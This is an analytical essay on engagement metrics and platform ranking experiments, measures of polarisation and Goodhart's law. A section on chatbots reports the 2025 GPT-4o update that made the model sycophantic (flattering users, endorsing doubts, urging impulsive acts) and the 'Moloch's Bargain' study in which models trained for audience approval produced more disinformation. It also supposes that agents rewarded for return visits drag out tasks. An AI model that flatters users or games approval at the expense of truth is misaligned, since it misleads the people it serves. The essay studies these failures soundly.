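*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the effects of reducing exposure to echo chambers. For some of the 23,377 participants, the researchers down-ranked all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics, as strongly as possible without leaving feeds nearly empty. Like-minded content averaged 36.2% of these users' feeds, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Over the three months, the change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

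Michael Wagner, a professor assigned to evaluate the rigour of the collaboration with Meta, judged the studies rigorous but concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook made 63 emergency changes to its feed around the election, while the experiment was running. The changes were meant to make untrustworthy news less visible, and the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24%. The control group in the chronological-feed experiment therefore had an algorithm that showed less untrustworthy news than Facebook's usual one. This weakens any claim that the usual algorithm protects people from misinformation, but it doesn't show that the polarisation result would have been different.

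An independent experiment on X produced the same null result. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 US users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but left a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation almost unchanged (−0.004).

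Switching the algorithm on did shift other opinions, moving an index of views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching it off for people who were used to it shifted nothing. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. That is plausible, though people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways the survey missed. The experiment can't show how much of the conservative tilt came from optimising engagement, since X's owner influences what the algorithm promotes. A dashboard showing only engagement and affective polarisation would have looked entirely healthy despite the shift in views.

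### Why these findings can all hold

Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt about the other side straight after each tweet, while the Meta and X experiments asked how they felt in general, weeks later. A nasty tweet can sour someone's view for a few minutes without changing their answer to a survey weeks later. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta researcher, and Juliana Schroeder (2023) argue in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* that settled attitudes rarely respond to short-term product changes, and that surveys should also ask about specific experiences with content. They cite an internal Facebook study in which large changes to the algorithm did not change general measures of well-being. But if general surveys can't detect a real change within three months, critics of the platforms can't use them to demonstrate harm in that time either.

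A trial also needs to be large enough to detect small effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings for six months and found that they lowered affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects at least four times as large. Because a trial's precision grows with the square root of its size, their design would need roughly 370,000 people, about sixteen times as many, to rule out an effect of 0.03. That is a lot for a university, but Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the US at the time.

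A chronological feed is also an imprecise test of this question because it changes several things at once. It removed uncivil posts from Facebook feeds but added political and untrustworthy ones, and these changes may have cancelled out. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* describes a more targeted experiment, in which researchers moved only hostile political posts. According to Stray and colleagues, this shifted feelings by 2.1 degrees on a 100-point scale within ten days, in a country where affective polarisation has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year. How a platform ranks posts can therefore change affective polarisation, even though switching to a chronological feed didn't.

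No experiment on individuals can settle the last difference. When researchers change one person's feed, that person's friends, newspapers and politicians still operate under the old ranking. If engagement ranking does its damage by rewarding politicians and publishers for divisive posts, both arms of the trial suffer equally and the difference between them is zero. Ravi Iyer and Schroeder think the largest effects arise this way. They may be right, but their evidence is suggestive at best about the size of the effect. It consists of laboratory studies, experiments on what algorithms reward, and testimony from publishers, politicians and civil society groups.

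There is good evidence that engagement ranking on Twitter picked angrier political posts than users wanted, but little evidence either way about whether such rankings make a population more hostile over the years. A platform can act on the first finding without settling the second question, because the metric was already ranking political posts poorly for users.

### Facebook's change of metric in 2018

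In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly posts that got friends and family talking, over material that people consumed passively. This was sensible, because time spent watching videos is a poor measure of whether anyone is better off, and a conversation between friends seems closer to what a social network is for. But software can't measure meaning directly, so the feed had to rely on signals such as comments and reshares, which people also produce when they quarrel. In the town forum's formula, the same decision would raise the weight of a reply, which is what puts the insult on top.

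Iyer and Schroeder report that Facebook later changed the weights of reactions, stopped optimising for comments and reshares on political content, and reduced the influence of those two signals on everything else. These changes followed internal studies which found that removing some of these incentives led to fewer reports of bullying, fewer views of misinformation and less violent or graphic content. Similarly, in the experiment that hid reshares, users without them saw much less political content from untrustworthy sources.

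By 2023 Facebook said publicly that many of its ranking models used time spent viewing, and Iyer and Schroeder asked whether optimising for that would also spread divisive content. The company had replaced one engagement metric with another, found that the new one rewarded quarrels, and still relied partly on the kind of signal it had meant to demote. Each metric recorded what users did but not why. Switching metrics changed which provocations were rewarded, and only the company's retreat on political content addressed the type of post where the problem was worst.

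Ravi Iyer helped with this work at Facebook and thinks the company deserves credit for it, so he is well informed but hardly neutral. His account is better evidence about what Facebook undid than about how much harm the 2018 change caused.

### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot's makers can train it on users' reactions, even though it has no feed to rank. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days later.

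OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness and safety. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse.

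The new version of the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, but none of the evaluations used to decide on release tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares a small group of users given the new version with the rest, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

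The A/B test didn't help because it judged the model by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and training had just pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up. A model that had learned to please would pass whether or not it had become more useful. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were the only measurement with different errors. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That is probably an improvement, though people can stay satisfied for a long time with an adviser who always agrees with them.

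OpenAI gave no figures for how much approval the update gained or how much more the model flattered. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured both gains in approval and the accompanying harms in a simulation. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about real products, candidates and news stories. For each subject, a model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people, all played by gpt-4o-mini with different life stories, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the message most of the audience preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both messages. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked messages on new subjects for falsehoods and other harms.

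| Task and model (second version of the training) | Win rate against the untrained model | Harm checked | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
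| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm that El and Zou examined, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Some falsehoods were small. In one post about a bombing in Quetta, the trained model reported 80 deaths where the news story had at least 78. Nobody had rewarded lying itself, but the audience picked the livelier message and could not check whether it was true.

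The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is in the first row of the table. It is correct, but it starts from a very low base and amounts to about 31 more false posts per thousand. On the same task, Llama became more truthful while also winning more often, so success and disinformation tend to rise together, but not always. Two of the abstract's other pairings combine results from different runs. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation and populism, and for sales it takes the gain and the harm from different versions of the training. Figures from the same run still show harm rising with the gain, and Llama's election disinformation rose by 26%.

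Twenty personas played by one model are a poor stand-in for the public. They share whatever tastes gpt-4o-mini has, and they choose once, with no chance to be let down by the product or to read a correction. El and Zou did test one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated 55.9%. This supports using the simulation to predict what sells, but they ran no such test for posts or campaign statements. Real audiences might punish falsehoods that the simulated one missed, and they might reward outrage more than a polite language model does.

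For personal AI agents, engagement could be an even worse target. An agent that settles a refund in one exchange produces less recorded activity than one that returns to the user four times with questions. If the maker rewards return visits, it favours the second agent. This is an argument from incentives, not a finding, but it suggests that heavy use of an agent, unlike heavy use of a video site, may mean that the user's job isn't done.

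### Checks before engagement becomes a target

A platform should first find out whether engagement rises or falls with what users say they value, for each kind of content. It can draw a random sample of posts, ask users whether they want more like them and how each post left them feeling about other people, and compare the answers with clicks, replies and viewing time. It should do this separately for each topic, because an average can hide topics where more engagement goes with worse answers. The sample has to include posts that the current ranking places low, because the link between engagement and users' answers will look weaker than it is if only top-ranked posts are sampled. Where a signal goes with worse answers, the platform should stop using it for that topic, as Facebook did with comments on political content.

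User ratings also need a counterweight, given how they affected the other side's tweets in the Twitter audit. A platform that cares about relations between groups should track how often each group sees civil posts from the other, and set a minimum for this before it starts optimising.

The platform should decide whether to release an update using a measure that was not used in training. If thumbs ratings are part of the reward, they can't also be used to judge the release. The platform should test the complete update as well as its parts, and give the people who use it at length before release the power to delay it. For any system that writes, someone should measure the rate of false statements before and after training and report both rates, since a percentage increase from a tiny base gives a manager very little information.

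Trials should be large enough to detect the smallest effect that would matter across the population. They should test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off, because the X experiment would have found no political effect if it had only switched it off. If switching a ranking off doesn't undo the effects of switching it on, the platform can't count on reversing a mistake and should start with a small share of users. It also has to log every other change to the feed during the trial, because such changes can affect the control group, which had 63 of them in one earlier trial.

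The effect on people who write posts is the hardest to test. A platform can partly test it by introducing new weights in some regions several months before others and comparing what politicians and publishers produce in each group. News crosses regional borders, so this comparison will probably understate the effect.

Finally, the platform should compare engagement with the alternative it would actually use. A chronological feed can have risks too. On Facebook, it showed people more political content and more untrustworthy content, and they used the site much less.

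## Choosing and testing a measure of polarisation

A platform that finds engagement a poor guide for ranking political posts could instead rank them to reduce polarisation. It would first have to choose a measure. *The evolving study of political polarization* (Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues, 2026) describes about a dozen kinds of polarisation, and a ranking that reduces one kind may leave the others unchanged.

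### What each measure leaves out

The oldest approach measures how far apart people's opinions are. Researchers ask people to place themselves on a scale, for example from 0 (left) to 10 (right), and calculate the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Others count how many people are near the middle. Ginzburg (2025) points out in *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* that both methods fix the centre in advance. His alternative measures polarisation around any point *c* the researcher chooses. Rearranged for a 0–10 scale, his formula gives a voter at position *x* a score of (*c* − *x*)/*c* if they are left of *c*, and (*x* − *c*)/(10 − *c*) if they are right of it. Polarisation around *c* is the average score.

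If three equal groups of voters are at 3, 5 and 7, and the group at 7 moves to 6, the variance falls from 2.67 to 1.56. Polarisation around 3 also falls, from 0.29 to 0.24, but polarisation around 7 rises from 0.29 to 0.33, because someone at 7 is now further from the other voters on average.

Something similar happened in the United States between 2008 and 2012. In the surveys Ginzburg analysed, the variance of voters' positions fell by 0.52%, and the share of voters between 4 and 6 rose from 48.4% to 50.4%, so a dashboard with either figure would have shown a slight improvement. By Ginzburg's measure, polarisation over the same period fell around every position left of 5 and rose around every position right of it. The variance also fell after the 2004 and 2016 elections, while polarisation around conservative positions rose. Ginzburg's formula can also give an odd result. If every voter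 held the same far-left position, polarisation around the middle would be 1, the maximum, even though nobody disagreed.

Neither of these measures records dislike. People can want very different tax rates and still look after each other's children.

The feeling thermometer measures dislike directly by having people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap between a person's two ratings is the usual measure of affective polarisation. In a survey after the 2024 US election, Democrats rated other Democrats 75.9 on average, and Republicans rated Democrats 30.3, according to *Election 2024 Report*. The wording of the question matters because people often dislike the other side's politicians more than its voters, as Erdogan and colleagues note. The measure also works best with two parties. *Dynamics of sociopolitical polarization and effects of misperception-correcting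 information*, a study of Brazil, points out that most research comes from the US, where the two sides are fairly easy to identify. In a country with six parties, researchers have to decide whether a voter's "other side" is the party they like least or an average of all five rivals, and the result depends on that choice.

Social distance is closer to daily life. Surveys ask how people would feel about having a friend, or a son- or daughter-in-law, from the other party. But the answers are about imagined situations, and people may act differently in real ones.

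Perceived polarisation is how far apart people believe the two sides to be. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, asked 500 Americans about environmentally friendly shopping and had them guess how a typical member of the other party would answer. Democrats guessed that the average Republican was against green products, but the average Republican was moderately in favour. It makes sense for a platform to correct such mistakes, but it should aim for accuracy rather than a lower figure. If the two sides really are 40 points apart on an issue, convincing people that the distance is 10 misleads them.

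A text classifier, like the one behind the hostility index, can score posts as a feed loads, but it is hard to know what it has learned to detect. Stray and colleagues planned to use a classifier for "nuance" in their trial of alternative rankings, but dropped it after finding that it mostly tracked comment length. They also dropped classifiers for profanity and flirtation, which flagged too many constructive comments. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, ran people's messages to a chatbot through Perspective, a Google tool that scores toxicity, and found that most of the flagged messages were about sensitive topics such as immigration or abortion. Even a perfect classifier would only measure what people write, and many people who despise their opponents write politely or don't post at all.

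### Three ways to shrink the same gap

Suppose people rate their own side 80 and the other side 30, so the thermometer gap is 50. The platform changes its ranking, and in the next survey the gap is 40. At least three things could explain the drop.

| What happened | Own side | Other side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| People warmed to their opponents | 80 | 40 | 40 |
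| People cooled towards their own side | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| The angriest quarter stopped answering | 75 | 35 | 40 |

In the last row, a quarter of the original respondents had rated their own side 95 and the other side 15, while everyone else had answered 75 and 35. When that quarter leaves, the average gap shrinks even though nobody has changed their mind. People appear to have warmed slightly to the other side and cooled slightly towards their own, so splitting the gap into its two ratings doesn't reveal the problem. The platform has to compare the same people's answers before and after, and check who left.

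Lira Luttges and colleagues tested whether people would come to like the other party's supporters more after talking to an AI that played one of them. In one experiment, 1,104 Democrats spent five minutes with a chatbot that either played a typical Republican or debated whether cats or dogs are better. Before and after the chat, the researchers measured only warmth towards Republicans, so cooling towards Democrats could not produce the effect. The Republican chatbot raised warmth by about 10 points more than the control chatbot. A week later 84% of participants came back, with no significant difference in return rates between the groups, so selective dropout probably didn't distort the comparison. By then the effect had shrunk to about 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

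One of their earlier experiments does less well on the same check. It measured warmth only after the chat, and the researchers excluded people who, for example, had switched browser tabs more than twice. They recruited 753 Democrats and ended up with 198 in the Republican-chatbot group and 244 and 237 in two control groups. If the groups were equal at the start, with 251 people each, the first group lost 53 people and the others lost 7 and 14. The people lost from the first group may well have been those who least liked talking to a Republican. But their absence can't explain the whole result. The remaining members of the first group rated Republicans 29 on average, against 17 in the control groups. Even if all 53 had answered 0, the first group's average would still have been 23.

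Kim and colleagues recorded both ratings and found that the gap could fall for opposite reasons. They had 1,983 US adults discuss a political issue with a chatbot that claimed to belong to the participant's own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. The comparison group talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. When a chatbot from the other party agreed with people, their gap was 5.3 points lower than the comparison group's, mostly because they felt 4.3 points warmer towards the other party. When a chatbot from their own party disagreed, the gap was 3.1 points lower, but mostly because they felt 2.3 points colder towards their own party. Anyone who saw only the gap would have counted both as successes, although the second group hardly liked their opponents any better. After a month, neither effect on the gap was detectable.

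### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Those experiments lasted minutes, whereas Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. They called the trial the Prosocial Ranking Challenge because they chose three of the rankings through a competition between research teams. The trial included 9,386 US users of Facebook, X and Reddit. A browser extension changed the feeds of all but 2,729 of them, who formed a control group and kept each platform's own ranking.

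The researchers measured affective polarisation with an index that averages the thermometer gap and the gap in how comfortable people were having friends from each party. They measured user experience by asking whether people had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. In the table, effects on polarisation and experience are in standard deviations, effects on time are in minutes per day, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

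| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up compassionate, curious or reasoned posts and comments | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
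| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news sources | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

All five rankings lowered polarisation in the sample, but only two did so significantly, and the trial was too small to show which worked best. Across all five, the thermometer gap fell by about 1.5 degrees. This estimate is less certain than the one for the whole index, as its 95% interval runs from a fall of 3 degrees to almost exactly zero. Roughly half the fall came from people warming to the other party and half from their cooling towards their own, and neither change was significant separately. Some of the fall may therefore be the kind that Kim and colleagues found when people heard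 disagreement from their own side.

Selective dropout is a less likely explanation. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, but the researchers found no sign that the rankings changed who answered. They also compared each person's answers with that person's earlier ones.

Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes in advance. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, there is about a 40% chance of at least one false positive if the new rankings have no effect. After a strict correction for this, the worsening in user experience would still be statistically significant, but the polarisation result would not. A strict correction may be excessive, since most of the rankings were built to reduce polarisation and all five results are in the same direction. But the evidence that the new feeds were slightly less pleasant is stronger than the evidence that they made people less hostile.

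Nobody knows why the experience got worse. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the team had too little chance to test its rankings on users first, or that news about the other side is "a downer". A commercial platform could do the testing. If the news itself is the problem, the platform would have to decide how much unpleasantness to accept for a small fall in polarisation.

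The results on time spent were more encouraging for platforms. People spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X, where they had averaged around three minutes. Total time across the three fell by about 11 seconds out of eight and a half minutes, which could be due to chance. However, Diverse Approval cut time on X by half a minute a day while most of the other rankings raised it, so a platform can't assume that its own users will stay.

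Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking for everyone, because their extension couldn't change feeds on phones and left friends, politicians and journalists working under the old ranking. These are good reasons, but nobody has measured how much difference they make. The team has also described the effects of a changed algorithm as permanent and potentially compounding, but the trial doesn't establish either, since the surveys took place while the rankings were running.

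A ten-day trial on X, published in *Science* in 2025, reranked hostile political posts and found a somewhat larger effect. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four of eight signs. Moving such posts down the feed made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and moving more of them up made people 2.5 degrees colder. The intervals around both estimates come close to zero. The first change cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, while the second raised it by only 23%, so a modest increase seems to have shifted feelings about as much as near-total removal did in the opposite direction. Reranking also changed how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but not how they remembered feeling when the trial was over.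 The researchers detected no effect on time spent, likes or reposts.

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with this 2.1, but the two figures measure different things. Piccardi and colleagues asked only about feelings towards the other party, whereas the 1.5 also includes people cooling towards their own. If about half of the 1.5 came from warming towards the other party, the comparable figure is closer to 0.7. The participants also differed, because Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political or social content. Both trials indicate that ranking can change how people feel about their opponents, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

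### Whether a smaller gap makes politics safer

Many people worry about affective polarisation because of what it might lead to. *A post-Brexit intergroup contact intervention reduces affective polarization between Leavers and Remainers* cites studies in which affective polarisation predicts discrimination in hiring, tolerance of rule-breaking by one's own candidates, and support for political violence. These are mostly correlations, and *Putting the affect into affective polarisation* describes the correlations with anti-democratic attitudes as weak and inconsistent. Something else, such as a threatening election, might make people both dislike their opponents and excuse violence. If so, a platform that reduced the dislike would not reduce support for violence.

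Experiments can test this by changing how people feel and measuring the effects. *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* (Broockman, Kalla and Westwood, 2023) reports five such experiments, with 12,341 participants in total. In one method, participants played a money-sharing game with someone they believed was an unusually generous member of the other party. The changes in feeling were equivalent to reversing three decades of rising affective polarisation, yet the researchers found no evidence of an effect on many political outcomes, such as how people responded to information about their representatives in Congress. Only general attitudes towards other people changed.

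Voelkel, Chu and colleagues (2023) tested three interventions on 8,385 people and reached a similar conclusion in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes*. Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu later compared 25 treatments in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. Many of these reduced animosity, but only some reduced support for undemocratic practices, according to *How to reduce partisan animosity*, a Niskanen Center interview with the sociologist Robb Willer. Both outcomes can therefore improve together, but a treatment that reduces animosity may not reduce support for undemocratic practices.

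Neither the Prosocial Ranking Challenge nor the chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues found any effect on support for partisan violence. A null result can mean that polarisation and support for violence are not linked, or that the study could not have detected a link. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the 95% interval for support for violence runs from a fall of about 0.015 standard deviations to a rise of about 0.055. If support for violence followed polarisation one for one, it would have fallen by 0.027, which the interval makes unlikely. If the link were a fifth as strong, the fall would have been about 0.005, which a trial of this size could not distinguish from zero. The result for empathy towards the other party is even less informative, because its interval includes a gain of 0.067, more than twice the improvement in polarisation.

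Another weakness of the question about violence is that an intervention has little room to improve the average if almost everyone already rejects violence. Kim and colleagues report that most people answered near the bottom of the scale, rarely going above 20 out of 100. The people a society should worry about may be a fraction of a percent of the population, so a survey of two thousand would contain only a handful of them.

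The experiments by Broockman and colleagues are better evidence against a strong link, because they changed people's feelings more. Their effect was equivalent to three decades of change, or about 18 degrees at the rate of 0.6 degrees a year that Stray and colleagues use. That is twelve times the effect of the new rankings. But a feeling acquired in an afternoon may not have the same consequences as one that has shaped someone's friendships and reading for twenty years, and no experiment has lasted long enough to test that.

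Some evidence points the other way. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes research by You and Lee, who found that people overestimate how much their own party wants them to dislike the other one. Correcting this belief reduced both affective polarisation and support for partisan violence. That doesn't prove that the drop in affective polarisation caused the drop in support for violence, since the corrected belief could have affected each separately. But it suggests that platforms could instead try to change what people think their own side expects of them.

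These findings suggest that the thermometer gap is a weak proxy for the risk of violence. Participants in these experiments had nothing to gain from faking warmth, so gaming does not explain the weak link, and better security would not fix it. The platform would need to measure attitudes to violence separately, along with actual threats and attacks. The "nuance" classifier shows how a weak proxy could also be gamed. It tracked comment length because its training data was poor, and if a platform had used it anyway, people who wanted attention would soon have learned to write longer comments. Attackers can similarly game a bridging algorithm by faking approval from both sides.

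How much this matters depends on the goal. *Does affective polarization contribute to democratic backsliding in America* finds scant evidence of a direct link between affective polarisation and the erosion of US democracy, but argues that affective polarisation is still worth reducing because it has probably made democracy work less well. If the goal is for people to settle disputes without lasting hostility, as in the town forum, reducing dislike of opponents is part of the goal, and the thermometer measures something close to it. If the goal is to prevent violence, a smaller gap is very weak evidence that a platform has succeeded.

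### Disagreement that a platform should leave alone

A platform would be wrong to push all of these measures as low as they would go. If there were no spread of opinions, everyone would agree about everything. If there were no thermometer gap, people would feel as warmly towards a party that wanted to take away their vote as towards the one defending it. Democracies need an opposition, and groups with a real grievance have often had to make other people uncomfortable before anyone dealt with it.

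The usual reply is that the goal is to reduce hostility, not disagreement. Stray and colleagues write that they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people's feelings about the parties changed while their own positions on the issues did not, which shows that the two can change separately. The reply defends the goal well, but a platform can only optimise a metric, and the metrics in these trials don't separate hostility from disagreement so neatly.

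Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both the average Republican and the average Democrat to find valuable. A complaint that mattered greatly to one side but bored the other would have had little chance of being selected. Challenging Stereotypes removed the most political fifth of each feed and filtered out replacements that were strongly partisan or very pessimistic. Piccardi and colleagues used eight signs to identify hostile posts, including opposition to bipartisanship, a position voters can hold for good reasons. But they required at least three other signs, and they moved posts without deleting any. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they were cautious about removal because of concerns over censorship.

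A platform can check for this by tracking the spread of opinions, which it does not want to lower, and how often posts that criticise each party reach people outside that party's opponents. If hostility falls while both figures hold steady, people are probably arguing as much as before but with less contempt. If all three fall, the ranking may be hiding the argument.

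## Deciding how hard to push a metric

After choosing a metric, a platform must decide how hard to optimise it. The safe limit depends on how well the metric tracks the goal across all the options, and even more on how large the metric's rare, extreme errors are.

### Picking the best of N

Suppose every ranking rule has a metric score and a goal value, and the two are jointly normal (on a scatter plot, they form an oval cloud) with correlation ρ. In standard deviations from the average,

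expected goal value of the winner = ρ × the winner's metric score.

The winner's score rises slowly with the number of rules the platform tests.

| Rules tested | Winner's expected metric score | Expected goal value, ρ = 0.5 | Expected goal value, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 4.37 |

Under these assumptions, searching more rules always helps, but each further gain requires searching far more of them. At ρ = 0.5, going from 10 rules to 1,000 adds 0.85 standard deviations to the goal, and going from 1,000 to a million adds 0.81. Improving the metric often takes less effort than searching more. If the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the winner among 1,000 rules improves from 1.62 to 1.94 standard deviations on the goal. The old metric would need about 12,000 rules to match that.

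Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, work through the same model in the metric's own units. The genuine share of the winner's lead is then ρ², the shrinkage factor from the regressional case, so at ρ = 0.5 three quarters of the lead is luck. They conclude that only better proxies help and stronger optimisation does not. This is too strong for their own model, in which stronger optimisation increases both the genuine gain and the illusory one.

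A platform can use this arithmetic to decide how many rules to search only if the errors remain normally distributed as far out as the winning rule. The winner among a million rules is nearly five standard deviations from the mean, and a pilot study of a few hundred rules will contain none that extreme.

### When large errors are less rare

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the metric *M* as the goal *G* plus an error, and examine how *M* and *G* are related among the top scorers alone. They find that the relationship depends on the tail of the error distribution (how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger). If errors are normally distributed, very large ones almost never occur. With exponential errors, each extra unit of size cuts the odds by the same factor. With power-law errors, each doubling of size cuts the odds by the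 same factor, so enormous errors do occur.

The next table compares the three for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. The errors have the same standard deviation in every column, and the metric and the goal correlate at 0.96 overall. Each entry is the average goal value of the selected options.

| Options selected | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
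| Top 5% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Top one in a million | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.52 |

When a metric's errors are normally distributed, an option rarely scores very high by luck alone, so most top scorers are good. Among them, the correlation between metric and goal still shrinks as selection narrows, but very slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that the metric remains useful down to roughly the top exp(−1/(2ε²)) of options, where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. If metric and goal correlate at 0.99, this limit is about one option in 50 billion.

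When errors are exponentially distributed, an error that exceeds a given size does so by the same expected amount, whatever that size is. Once the bar is above 1, the highest possible goal value, every option needs a positive error to clear it, and the margin by which it clears the bar carries no information about its goal value. Raising the bar further then removes good and bad options in equal proportion. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law, because further optimisation is useless but harmless.

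When a power-law error exceeds a large threshold, it does so on average by an amount proportional to the threshold, which in the example is half. Suppose the bar is at 2. An option with a goal value of 1 needs an error of at least 1 to clear the bar, and its expected score if it clears is 2.5. An option with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 2, and its expected score if it clears is 3. Among the options that clear the bar, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher. This is the strong Goodhart's law, in which raising the bar lowers the goal value.

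Even then, the average goal value only falls back towards 0.50, the average for a random pick, so this model has a turning point but no severe failure. If the errors are independent of the goal, a better option always has a better chance of scoring above any threshold, so selection can't do worse than chance.

That protection disappears when errors depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every goal value, but the rare extreme errors are more extreme for worse options. Strong optimisation then drives the expected goal down without limit. Researchers validating the metric could find it unbiased and equally precise for good and bad options, and still miss this danger. Platforms have reason to worry, because many of the posts with the most extreme errors were designed to game the metric.

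### A rule of thumb and its assumptions

For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting no smaller a fraction of the options than

*f* = √(1/ρ² − 1).

With a correlation of 0.9 between the metric and the goal, that means stopping at about the top half of the options. With 0.99 it means stopping at the top 14%, and safely picking the top 1% would take 0.99995. Few companies have a metric that correlates with their goal at 0.9, and those that do are unlikely to consider keeping half their options.

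The rule assumes that the goal has a highest and lowest possible value, and that the errors follow a power law, are small, and are independent of the goal. It is also very rough. In the power-law column above, a platform following it would stop at the top 30%, even though the average goal value keeps rising until about the top 8%.

If the goal also follows a power law, the failure can require much narrower selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where the error is 1/256 the size of the goal's spread, it appears only when about one option in four million is selected. If the goal has the heavier tail, the metric becomes more reliable as selection narrows. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* extends the analysis to errors that depend on the goal.

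The rule is therefore a poor guide to exactly where to stop. It is more useful as a warning that a high correlation across all options is weak evidence about the top-scoring option.

### A recommender that underestimates addiction

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose metric fails in this way. A user has an intrinsic taste of 0.2 on a numerical scale, and the system recommends one piece of content, also a number, in each of 100 rounds. What the user watches gradually changes what they want. After *t* rounds, their current preference is

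(*k* × 0.2 + the sum of everything recommended so far) / (*k* + *t*).

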